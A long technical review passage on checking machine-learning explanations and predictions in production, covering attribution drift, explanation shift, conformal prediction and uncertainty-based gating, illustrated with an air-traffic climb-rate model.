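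*Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (Chraim, Janzing and Evans, 2026) tests a diagnostic system at Amazon on 35 production incidents with known causes. The system found the correct cause in 30 of them and matched the known answer exactly in 26. With a sample of 35, the true rate of finding the correct cause could plausibly be from about 71% to 94%. Engineers have used the system in over 800 incidents, but for these the paper reports only that feedback was positive. Positive feedback shows that the explanations were plausible but is weak evidence that they were true.

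Results from test systems are a poor substitute for recorded outcomes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, cites accuracies near 90% on testbeds, while a system in production at Alibaba had the right cause among its top three answers 68% of the time. The review warns that these figures come from different systems and use different measures, so the gap between them does not measure how much accuracy drops in production.

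All these results concern whether a diagnosis is correct, and none shows whether the system reached it the way its report describes.

### How many cases a rare error needs

Some statements should almost never be wrong, such as a statement that a climb will stay clear of other traffic. An operator may therefore have records with no errors and want to know how strong that evidence is.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs enough error-free cases to bring this chance below 5% when *p* is 1%, which takes 299. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free cases, and in general the number is about 3/*p*. If one error occurs, the 1% claim needs 473 cases instead of 299.

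A tool that serves 1,000 flights a day would collect 300,000 cases in ten months. But the count starts again whenever the developers retrain the model, unless they can argue that the old evidence still applies. The evidence also covers only the average flight. To support the 1% claim for one rare aircraft type, the operator needs 299 flights of that type, which takes almost three years at two flights a week.

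Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the far stricter targets for flight-critical software, such as one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. They also showed that an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about even odds of running that long again without a failure. They concluded that nobody can establish such rates by watching a system run, and they doubted that other available evidence could fill the gap. Monitoring therefore cannot confirm an explanation's claim that a system is this reliable.

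### When users act on the output

In the cases discussed so far, the outcome did not depend on what the user did with the output. In practice, a warning is often meant to prevent the predicted event.

Suppose the climb-rate tool warns on 100 flights that the aircraft will climb too slowly to pass safely above another one, and that 80 of these warnings would come true if the controller did nothing. The controller acts on the 80 most convincing warnings and ignores the other 20, of which 8 come true. An analyst would find that 8% of the warnings were right if every prevented conflict counted as a false alarm, or 40% if the flights on which the controller acted were left out. Both figures are far below the true 80%, and more data of the same kind would not correct them.

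Feng and colleagues study this problem for a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange early follow-up appointments for the patients it marks as high-risk. Some of those patients stay well because of the appointment, so the model's high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are, while its low-risk predictions look more accurate. The same bias can affect error attributions. If controllers intervene mostly on heavy aircraft, the aircraft type will seem to cause errors even though nothing is wrong with the model.

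Making the claim conditional on the action, for example "the risk is 30% without a follow-up and 20% with one", lets the analyst compare each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received. In simulations where the model suddenly became less accurate, Feng and colleagues found that checking conditional predictions for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allowed for the clinicians' actions. A method that ignored those actions was sometimes the fastest to detect the drop in accuracy and sometimes among the slowest. Conditional claims still rely on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the records.

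**Shadow operation** avoids the tool's influence by hiding its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran this way at a children's hospital for the first half of 2024, predicting the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Clinicians saw none of the predictions, and the researchers scored them against the actual stays. Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, stores explanations as well as predictions. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes the hospital's system, which calculates each cardiology outpatient's risk of unplanned hospitalisation or death within two years and returns the five most influential inputs by Shapley value. A later check of the explanations would need a log like this, but the full outcomes for each patient take two years to arrive.

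Nobody benefits from the tool during shadow operation, which also provides no evidence about how people will use the output. Shadow operation removes only the tool's influence, so controllers still prevent conflicts that they notice themselves, and some predicted events will be missing from the records.

**Randomised display** shows the output in some cases, chosen at random, and hides it in the rest. A difference in outcomes between the two groups then shows that the display affects what happens. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, go further and assign the predictions themselves at random, before any model exists. For a yes-or-no outcome they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

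$$N = \frac{2\,\chi^2_\delta\,m\,(1-m)}{d^2}$$

where *m* is the average of the event's frequencies in the two groups, *d* is the difference between them, and χ²_δ is 3.84 for a test at the 5% level. If a warning cuts the frequency of an event from 10% to 5%, each group needs about 213 cases. If it cuts it only to 9%, each needs about 6,600. These numbers are optimistic, because the formula places the expected result exactly at the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases.

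Whether an experiment is ethical depends on what its users lose. Hiding a useful warning from half the controllers is hard to justify, and showing them random warnings is unacceptable. Hiding only the *reasons* for a warning is much easier to defend and can be informative. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study in which 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. Across 3,735 reviews, no kind of explanation reliably improved their accuracy, but several made them more confident. An operator who judged the explanations by the reviewers' confidence would have concluded that they were working.

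In **cases left untouched**, the user saw the output and did nothing. These cases take no extra effort to collect, but like the 20 ignored warnings, they are not typical. The analyst can correct for this by weighting. If clinicians leave one in ten patients of a certain kind without a follow-up, each patient left without one counts ten times. This works only if some patients of every kind go without a follow-up. Feng and colleagues note that this is less likely when the model is more accurate, because clinicians then follow its advice more consistently.

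A hospital could leave some cases untouched by choosing follow-ups partly at random, at some risk to the patients who are not followed up. An air traffic service cannot leave a predicted conflict alone to see whether it happens. It could calculate where the aircraft would have gone without the controller's instruction, but that calculation needs a predicted climb rate, which is what the service was trying to check.

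## Monitoring explanations when outcomes arrive late or never

Some outcomes never arrive. A controller may prevent the predicted conflict, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Other outcomes take years, like those Amsterdam UMC predicts, or require a paid expert to determine them.

While outcomes are unavailable, the operator can still compare recent inputs, outputs and explanations with those from the training period to look for distribution shift, a change between the data used to build the model and the data it processes in use. Several monitoring methods use such comparisons in place of outcomes.

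### Attribution drift

Attribution drift is a change in how much each input matters to the model's outputs. To detect it, a program averages the size of each input's Shapley value over the training data, ranks the inputs, and compares this ranking with one from recent cases. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial version, meant to give early warning of falling accuracy without the expense of collecting outcomes. It compares the rankings by their normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

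$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of inputs, *f_i* is the input in place *i* of the training ranking, *f′_i* is the input in place *i* of the recent ranking, and *a*(*f*) is the attribution that input *f* had in training. The logarithm gives lower places less weight. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical, and Model Monitor raises an alert when it falls below 0.9.

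The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Feature attribution drift for models in production* uses the example of a college admissions model with three inputs. In training, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In use, the inputs rank in the reverse order. The numerator is then 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, and the denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The score is 0.69, so the system raises an alert.

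Smaller changes can easily go unnoticed. If only the SAT score and the grade average swap places, the NDCG is 0.93 and there is no alert, even though the model's most influential input has changed. The NDCG also depends on the recent attributions only through their order, so the grade average's attribution could rise from 0.50 to 0.69, just behind the SAT score's, and the NDCG would still be 1. The log format in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* has no field for the input responsible for an alert.

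AWS's documentation still gives the formula and the 0.9 level, but AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, while letting existing customers keep using it. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs everyone else to open-source tools, and *Clarify availability change* recommends computing Shapley-based importance on a schedule. Neither guide gives a formula or an alert level for comparing the results, so teams that move have to choose their own.

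If nobody has retrained the model, an alert means that the cases have changed in a way that alters which inputs matter most. Accuracy may not have fallen, and Decker and colleagues write that it is unclear when attribution monitoring reliably signals a loss of performance. If there is no alert, the inputs rank in roughly the same order of importance as they did in training. This is weak evidence about accuracy and no evidence that the stated reasons are true, because an attribution method that credits the wrong input may make the same mistake every month.

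### Explanation shift

A ranking discards most of the information in the attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis by Mougan Navarro (2025), uses all of it. An analyst computes attributions for recent cases and for cases from the training period that were held out of the model's training, then trains a separate classifier to tell from a case's attributions alone which group it belongs to.

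The measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen recent case a higher "recent" score than a randomly chosen older one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5 on cases the classifier was not trained on, the explanations have shifted.

In one of the thesis's experiments, the outcome was the product of two inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in training but had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. With 50,000 cases from each period, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no significant change in either input alone (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for the attributions. In another experiment, an input that did not affect the outcome shifted, and the attributions did not noticeably change. Monitoring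 attributions can therefore detect changes that affect the model's output while ignoring some that don't.

Mougan Navarro also increased the size of a shift step by step and measured how closely different signals followed it. One series used artificial data in which two inputs became more and more correlated. The other used a model of US incomes and a growing share of people from an ethnic group that was absent from its training data. The table gives the correlation between each signal and the size of the shift:

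| Signal | Inputs become correlated | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NDCG of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Distance between output distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The classifier was much better than NDCG. But for the new group, a simple test on the inputs did just as well without any explanations, and comparing the outputs was nearly as good in every case. The attributions were clearly more useful than the inputs only when the change was in how inputs occur together. These figures measure how closely each signal follows the size of the shift, and a signal can follow that closely without predicting how many more mistakes the model will make.

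Choosing an alarm level is also hard. When half of the new cases came from an unfamiliar group, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625, depending on which kinds of model and classifier Mougan Navarro combined. An operator would have to measure its own system's AUC in periods without a shift.

Unlike Amazon's alert, the classifier can help find the cause of a shift, because its weights show which attributions changed most. When an income model trained on 2014 data from California was applied to 2018 data from every state, the shift was largest in Puerto Rico and came mainly from the place-of-birth input.

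Attributions can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. In an example from the thesis, the outcome is the sum of two inputs plus noise, and the model correctly adds them. In training, the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In use, the ranges are swapped. Measured from the training averages, the first input's mean attribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. The classifier would separate the two periods perfectly, but the model is as accurate as before, so an operator who withdrew it because of the alarm would lose a good model.

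If the classifier can't tell the periods apart, and there were enough cases to reveal a difference, the model is probably using its inputs much as it did in training, though its outputs may no longer be correct.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Confidence-based estimation uses the probabilities a classifier assigns to its outputs to estimate its accuracy. If these probabilities are calibrated, their average is the expected share of correct outputs.

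Suppose a tool predicts whether each climbing aircraft will clear the traffic above it. In one month it rates 600 predictions as 95% reliable and 400 as 80% reliable, so the operator can expect 570 + 320 = 890 of the 1,000 to be right. The next month has more unusual flights, and the tool rates only 400 predictions at 95% and 600 at 80%. The expected number falls to 380 + 480 = 860. Without any radar data, the operator has learned that accuracy has probably fallen by three percentage points.

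Suppose that the unusual flights are harder than the tool's ratings imply, and only 65% of the predictions rated at 80% come true. The real number of correct predictions is then 380 + 390 = 770, but the estimate is still 860. The method needs probabilities that are calibrated on the live data, and Decker and colleagues note that calibration is particularly difficult under a distribution shift. Checking calibration requires outcomes, which the operator lacks. If the outcomes are only late, the operator can compare its old estimates with the measured accuracy once they arrive.

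An alarm from this method means that the model has become less confident, which usually deserves attention. An operator would see no alarm if all were well, but also if the model were confidently wrong. In either case, the estimate applies to the reliability statement, not to the stated reasons.

### Borrowing outcomes from similar cases

Decker and colleagues estimate performance differently and then attribute the change to particular inputs. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, has three steps:

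1. Pair the live cases with training cases so that the total difference across all pairs is as small as possible. The mathematics for this is called optimal transport.
2. Give each live case the known outcome of its partner, and calculate the model's error against that borrowed outcome.
3. Change some of the live inputs back to the partner's values, record how the error changes, and divide the change among the inputs with the Shapley formula.

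For example, suppose a live flight and its partner differ only in planned rate and departure latitude, and the partner climbed at 2,100 feet per minute. The network predicts 2,150 for the partner, an error of 50, and 1,750 for the live flight, an estimated error of 350 against the partner's actual rate. If only the partner's planned rate is changed to the live flight's value, the network predicts 1,700, an error of 400. If only the latitude is changed, it predicts 2,200, an error of 100. The planned rate therefore adds 350 to the error if it changes first and 250 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 300. The latitude adds 50 if it changes first and removes 50 if it changes second, so its share is zero. An engineer would start by checking the flight-plan data.

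This works if the shift changed the inputs but not the outcomes, as when a fault corrupts the planned rates but the aircraft climb as usual. For cases where that is only roughly true, Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities for a training case and its shifted counterpart never differ by more than ε, the estimated average error is off by at most 2ε, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The operator cannot measure ε without outcomes, but if it were 0.05, an estimated error of 0.20 would mean the true error could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30.

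The method did well on images with simulated faults such as fog and spatter on the lens. More than 85% of the borrowed outcomes were right. The correlation between an input's attributed share and the real change in performance ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, depending on the images and the fault. Comparing ordinary attributions before and after the shift never gave a correlation above 0.32.

The results were much weaker for tabular data, which is closer to the climb-rate network's inputs. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and checked whether the method's attributions to that column matched the real loss. The correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight tests and 0.43 in the other. Most of the alternatives they compared did even worse, but these correlations are too weak for an engineer to treat the named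 input as more than a place to start looking.

An alarm here means that the shift would make the model perform worse if outcomes still followed the old pattern. If there is no alarm, the operator knows only that the shift would be harmless under the same assumption.

### Several monitors at once

Since each signal misses something, an operator might run several and investigate whenever one of them raises an alarm. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, propose a framework of this kind, published in September 2026. It combines four monitors:

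- a comparison of the inputs with the highest Shapley attributions before and after a possible shift;
- the same comparison for a surrogate, which is a simple decision tree fitted to imitate the whole model;
- a classifier that tries to distinguish old inputs from new ones;
- confidence-based estimation.

They tested it on five datasets, mostly by adding random noise to the inputs of a trained model. Four of the runs with a type of model called a random forest show how loosely attributions and performance are connected. AUC here measures how well the model itself separates positive from negative cases:

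| Data and noise | AUC before | AUC after | Top five attributions still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending, Gaussian | 0.870 | 0.870 | 5 |
| Criminal risk scores (COMPAS), uniform | 0.708 | 0.707 | 3 |
| Artificial data, Gaussian | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 |
| Communities and crime, uniform | 0.902 | 0.811 | 1 |

On the COMPAS data, the attributions changed order while performance held steady. On the artificial data, performance dropped sharply but the top five attributions kept their order, probably because noise spoils individual predictions without changing which inputs the model relies on most on average. The confidence-based estimate revealed this drop, which is a good reason to run it alongside the attributions.

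Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. With strong noise in the age and race columns of the COMPAS data, the model's accuracy fell by about four percentage points in both the group that Zafar and colleagues call protected and the one they call privileged. But its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it wrongly marked as positive, rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged one. Age was not among the top five Shapley attributions with or without the noise. Calculating false-positive rates requires known outcomes, so an operator without them would not see these increases.

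The framework raised an alarm in all 22 runs, but every run included a shift. Twenty had added noise, and the other two had the change in household spending between 2017–2019 and the pandemic year of 2020. Without a run in which nothing changed, the framework's false alarm rate is unknown, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk that staff will tire of false alarms. Four independent monitors that each give a false alarm 5% of the time would together give at least one about 19% of the time. The surrogate's own rate may be higher than 5%, since decision trees often pick different inputs when refitted to another sample of the same data.

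So an alarm from FMMO means that something about the data has probably changed, but in several runs the change was harmless. FMMO raised an alarm in every test, so we can't tell from these tests what the absence of an alarm would mean.

### When the inputs stay the same and the world changes

Suppose airlines begin to climb more gently to save fuel but keep filing the same flight plans. The controller's message again reads 2,300 feet per minute, with +350 for the aircraft type and +150 for the planned rate, but the aircraft now climbs at 2,000. The attributions are unchanged because they depend only on the model, the inputs and the reference flight, all of which are the same. The model's confidence is also unchanged. A method that substitutes outcomes from earlier flights will use the old climb rates and detect no extra error.

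None of the monitors in this section would raise an alarm. The explanation may still be faithful, since the network's computation hasn't changed. But the output and its stated reliability are now wrong, and perhaps so is the claim about what makes aircraft climb.

Mougan Navarro presents this as a negative result for explanation shift. In a simplified version of the thesis's example, a model has learned that the outcome is twice the first input plus the second. The inputs are independent, with the same mean and spread. Then the weights swap, and the outcome becomes the first input plus twice the second. The distributions of the inputs, the model's outputs, the attributions and the outcomes are all unchanged. Leaving noise aside, the model used to account for all of the variation in the outcome and now accounts for 60% of it. Mougan Navarro does detect such a change from attributions, but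 only after fitting a second model to the new outcomes.

Nigenda and colleagues give an example from lending. When interest rates fall, monthly payments fall too, and lenders approve larger loans for the same income. A model trained when rates were higher keeps rejecting applicants whom lenders would now accept. Model Monitor detected the change by comparing the model's predictions with actual decisions.

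A better monitor would not remove this limit. Two situations can produce identical inputs but different outcomes, and a program that uses only the inputs and the model must give the same answer in both. Any estimate of performance without outcomes therefore requires an assumption about what has not changed. For the climb-rate network, someone who follows airline procedures and fuel prices can judge that assumption better than someone who watches the attributions.

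It often makes sense to obtain outcomes for a small sample of cases instead. With outcomes for roughly 390 independent cases, the operator can detect a fall in reliability from 90% to 86%, whether or not the inputs have changed. The operator should draw the sample at random from all cases, because sampling only after alarms would miss changes that don't trigger one.

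## Reporting the uncertainty of the output with the explanation

EASA's 2021 guidance allows quantified uncertainty as an alternative to measurements from operation. A system can compute this uncertainty before anyone knows the outcome, which is useful when outcomes are late or missing. The controller's message already includes such a figure: "within 300 feet per minute on nine flights out of ten". Its strength as evidence depends on how the developers obtained it.

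### Noise and missing knowledge

Two flights with identical inputs can climb at different rates, for example because one carries more fuel. This variation is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction may also be uncertain because the training data contained few similar flights, which is epistemic uncertainty. More data of the same kind would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the noise. What counts as noise depends on the inputs. If take-off mass is not an input to the network, differences in mass add noise, and much of that noise would disappear if mass were added as an input.

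Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. Suppose five networks predict 2,200, 2,250, 2,300, 2,350 and 2,400 feet per minute for a common jet, with a standard deviation of 71. For a rare type, they predict 1,900, 2,100, 2,300, 2,500 and 2,700, with a standard deviation of 283. Both averages are 2,300, but the larger standard deviation indicates that the data constrain the prediction much less for the rare type.

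A Bayesian method gives every possible setting of a network's weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. That calculation is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, a program randomly switches off a share of the network's units, runs the network on the flight, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. The spread of the results is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This method needs only one trained network, but its estimate depends on the share of units the developer chose to switch off.

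For yes-or-no outputs, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use entropy to separate the two parts, among other methods:

$$\text{epistemic} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here *K* is the number of models, *p_k* is the probability from model *k*, and *H* is the entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance. The term after the minus sign is the noise. If two models both give an aircraft a 50% chance of clearing the traffic above it, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it noise. If one model gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

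A small spread does not prove that the models are right, because networks trained on the same flights can all make the same mistake about a type missing from that data. Neither method guarantees how often the true value will fall within the stated range, so developers need past errors for such a guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns past errors into a range for the next output. For a 90% target it works like this:

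1. The developers set aside 99 past flights that they did not use for training.
2. They run the network on each flight and record the size of its error.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They multiply the target by the number of errors plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90, so they take the 90th smallest error.
5. If that error is 250 feet per minute, the system reports each prediction plus or minus 250. The controller reads 2,300 ± 250.

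The next flight adds a hundredth error. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest is at least 90%. This argument requires no assumption about the network or how the errors are distributed, and a bad network gets a wide range. It does require the flights to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 would have been equally likely. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) states the same condition for the guaranteed error rate.

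The 90% is an average over both the sets of flights that the developers might have set aside and the different kinds of flight. Because they set aside only 99 flights, the true rate for later flights will usually be somewhere between 83% and 95%. The rate can also differ between kinds of flight. Suppose 90% of flights are common jets, and the range holds for 93% of them. The overall rate would still be 90% if the range held for only 63% of the rare types (0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63%). A controller who read "nine flights out of ten" beside a rare type would then be misled, even though the guarantee holds on average.

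A distribution shift breaks the guarantee. If rare types grow to half of the traffic, the range holds for 78% of flights. If airlines start to climb more gently, so that every aircraft climbs 300 feet per minute more slowly than before, a range of ±250 holds for only about 37% of flights, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The message still shows ±250, because the system computed that number from old errors.

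Developers have several repairs, and each needs something that the basic method does not:

- They can calibrate each group of aircraft separately. This protects rare types whatever the mix of traffic, but a 90% range needs at least nine past errors in each group. It does not help when the aircraft within a group start to behave differently.
- They can divide each past error by the ensemble's spread for that flight, and multiply by the spread again for the new flight. The range is then wider for harder cases, if the spread really does track the errors.
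- They can weight past errors to match today's traffic. When rare types go from 10% to 50% of flights, each of their errors counts five times. This restores the guarantee only if the weights are right and aircraft with the same inputs still climb as they did before.
- They can adjust the range as outcomes arrive, which is known as adaptive conformal inference. The system aims for a miss rate α, which it raises by 0.001 after every hit and lowers by 0.009 after every miss. One miss then balances nine hits. Over 10,000 flights the actual miss rate will be within about one percentage point of 10%, whatever shift occurs. The system may have to report an unlimited range at times to achieve this, and it needs outcomes promptly.

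Only the last of these would work for the airlines' new climbs, because it monitors outcomes. So an applicant who relies on quantified uncertainty alone has no protection against this kind of change.

### Calibrated Explanations

Conformal prediction gives a range for the output. *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) also gives a range for the effect of each input. The method starts with Venn-Abers calibration, which turns a model's score for a yes-or-no question into a range of probabilities.

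Take the tool that predicts whether a climbing aircraft will clear the traffic above it. Venn-Abers calibration uses isotonic regression, which groups past flights with neighbouring scores and gives each group the share of its flights that cleared, so that the probability never falls as the score rises. The program doesn't know whether the new flight will clear, so it tries both answers. Suppose the new flight joins a group of eight past flights, six of which cleared. If the program counts the new flight as a failure, the share is 6/9, or 67%. If it counts it as a success, the share is 7/9, or 78%. The range is therefore 67% to 78%. A formula combines the ends into one estimate:

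$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = \frac{0.78}{1 - 0.67 + 0.78} = 0.70$$

With 60 successes among 80 past flights, the range would be only 74% to 75%, so its width mainly shows how much relevant data there was. One of the two answers must be correct, and the probability from that answer is calibrated if the flights are exchangeable. But calibration is a property of averages over many flights, so it does not guarantee that the range contains the true probability for an individual flight, although *Fast Calibrated Explanations* concludes that it must.

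To find the effect of an input, the program changes it, keeps the others fixed and calibrates the new result. For a category such as aircraft type, it tries every other value. For a number such as the planned climb rate, it tries three typical values from the other side of a nearby threshold. The effect is the original probability minus the average probability after the changes. If the original probability is 0.70 and changing the planned rate gives an average of 0.55, with a range of 0.48 to 0.64, the effect is 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15, with a range of +0.06 to +0.22.

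In one of the paper's examples, a model estimates a patient's probability of having diabetes at about 0.6. Glucose contributes +0.11, while age and number of pregnancies each contribute about −0.07. The range for blood pressure includes zero, so the user can see that blood pressure may have had no effect on the estimate. An ordinary attribution would have shown a bar for blood pressure without indicating this.

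The range is too narrow because the formula treats the original 0.70 as exact. Allowing for its own range of 0.67 to 0.78 could widen the effect's range to +0.03 to +0.30. The Venn-Abers guarantee also does not cover an altered flight such as a turboprop with an airliner's planned climb rate, because it is not exchangeable with real past flights. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically and shows how poor calibration on altered inputs can degrade both local and global explanations. Because the basic method changes one input at a time, it would show no effect for aircraft type if the network could determine the type from the registration.

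The climb-rate network outputs a rate instead of a probability. For such models, *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds past errors, with their signs, to the prediction to get a distribution of possible outcomes. If the network predicts 2,300 feet per minute, and 12 of 99 past flights climbed more than 300 feet per minute slower than predicted, the chance that this aircraft climbs at less than 2,000 is about 12% to 13%. The method can then explain either the predicted climb rate or that probability, and the probability may be closer to what a controller wants to know.

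The original paper tests the method on 25 datasets, with 20 cases from each. When only the random seed changed over 30 runs, the largest effect did not vary, apart from rounding, because the method involves almost no random sampling. When the team also drew new training and calibration data and refitted the model each time, the variance of the largest effect averaged 0.012 for random forests and 0.015 for boosted trees. Löfström and colleagues call this fairly robust because the models' own probabilities varied about as much. But a variance of 0.012 is a standard deviation of 0.11, as large as the effect of glucose in the diabetes example. They did not test how often the stated ranges contained the effect from a refitted model, so these results don't show whether the ranges are reliable.

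A controller also needs the explanation quickly. Löfström and colleagues cut the average time from 0.22 seconds to 0.002 by making the changes to the calibration data in advance. The fast version loses the thresholds for when an effect applies, and it is little use for explaining a plain number, because every flight then gets the same relative effects on a different scale.

### Withholding explanations when the output is uncertain

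A system could also use output uncertainty to decide whether to show an explanation and which kind to show. Zhu and colleagues propose that if epistemic uncertainty is high, the system should withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training for this case. If only the noise is high, it should show a counterfactual, since similar cases can have different outcomes. If both are low, it should show a feature attribution.

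They tested parts of the rule on ten tabular datasets, using three ways of estimating uncertainty. They measured how unstable an attribution was by making small changes to the input and recording the largest change in the attribution relative to the change in the input. More noise generally went with less stable attributions, but not strongly. With the ensemble method, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. They then removed the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty, which should have strengthened the link. It did on eight datasets with one method, but with the ensemble method it strengthened the link on four and weakened it on five.

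The counterfactuals were closer where there was more noise, as the rule predicts. However, Zhu and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest training case with a different recorded label. They don't require the model to predict that label, so the case may not be a counterfactual for the model. Their evidence for withholding explanations is mainly two examples, a glass sample unlike the rest of the data and a strange image of a digit. Both explanations look useless, but two extreme cases can't show how often the rule would be right.

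In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) compute the epistemic uncertainty first and compare it with a threshold. Cases above the threshold get either no explanation or a more thorough one. Fifty runs with Monte Carlo dropout take 1% of the computation of the 5,000 runs that LIME, a popular explanation method, needs for one case, so withholding half of the explanations cuts the total computation to 51% of what explaining every case would take.

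For the main test they took 500 cases from each of three datasets, added ten levels of random noise to the inputs, and compared the Shapley rankings before and after. They counted an explanation as stable if at least 85% of the pairs of inputs kept their order (a Kendall correlation of 0.7). Their precision and recall figures imply these shares of stable explanations when the system withholds half:

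| Dataset | All explanations | Shown half | Withheld half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 65% | 74% | 55% |
| Bean varieties | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice varieties | 88% | 100% | 75% |

On beans and rice, almost every explanation the gate let through was stable, but so were most of the ones it withheld. When it withheld only the most uncertain 10% on beans, about nine in ten of the withheld explanations were unstable. On wine, the gate was weak at any setting. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to subjective quality labels, which make the model uncertain almost everywhere. With a neural network and LIME, withholding half of the wine explanations lowered the average stability from 0.747 to 0.725. Results were also weaker on a fourth dataset, on proteins in bacteria.

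High output uncertainty predicted unstable explanations, strongly on some datasets and weakly on others. Part of this success may come from the test itself, since adding noise to an input tends to both raise the model's uncertainty and disturb the explanation. But in a separate test that measured uncertainty before adding any noise, the most uncertain third of cases still had clearly the least stable explanations.

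Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty predicts unfaithful explanations, but their evidence for this is much weaker. When they replaced the inputs that the explanation ranked highest with typical values, the output changed less for uncertain cases. They infer that the explanations had ranked the wrong inputs highest. However, the output might have changed little because no input had much influence in those cases, and an explanation that assigned little importance to every input would then be correct. Replacing lower-ranked inputs in the same cases would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. They also added columns of random numbers and retrained the models, and the explanations assigned more importance to these columns for uncertain cases. But a model can use a random column, and a faithful explanation should then assign importance to it.

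The gate also passes any confident output. A network that recognises aircraft by their registrations may be confident and accurate, so the controller would still see "aircraft type" as the reason. The gate withholds the reasons for uncertain outputs, which are the ones a controller most needs to judge. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest showing the uncertainty with the reasons, which avoids that problem.

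### Explaining the uncertainty

A controller who reads "2,300 ± 900" may want to know why the range is so wide. An uncertainty attribution assigns each input a share of the uncertainty instead of a share of the prediction. An explanation such as "uncertain mainly because of the departure airport" might prompt the controller to recall an unusual local procedure, or the developers to collect data on more flights from there.

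*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. One applies Shapley values to the uncertainty. Another uses a generative model to change the input until the prediction becomes more certain, and reports what changed. A third computes an ordinary attribution for each member of an ensemble and takes the variance of each input's share across members. If the share of aircraft type is +350 in all three members of an ensemble but the share of the planned rate is +50, +150 and +250, the disagreement comes from the planned rate.

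The third method can show uncertainty that does not exist. Suppose one network attributes +500 to the type and nothing to the registration, while another does the reverse. Both predict 2,300 for the flight, but each input's share differs by 500 between them. These differences cancel in the prediction, which the method does not account for because it treats each input separately.

Conformal ranges can also be explained. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) examines how much each input contributes to a conformal range. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) gradually restricts the calibration data to cases near the current one to see whether the range narrows. If the range shrinks from ±250 to ±150 when only similar flights are used, much of the original width came from unrelated flights. The paper calls this a diagnosis of the calibration and does not claim to measure the true noise or epistemic uncertainty.

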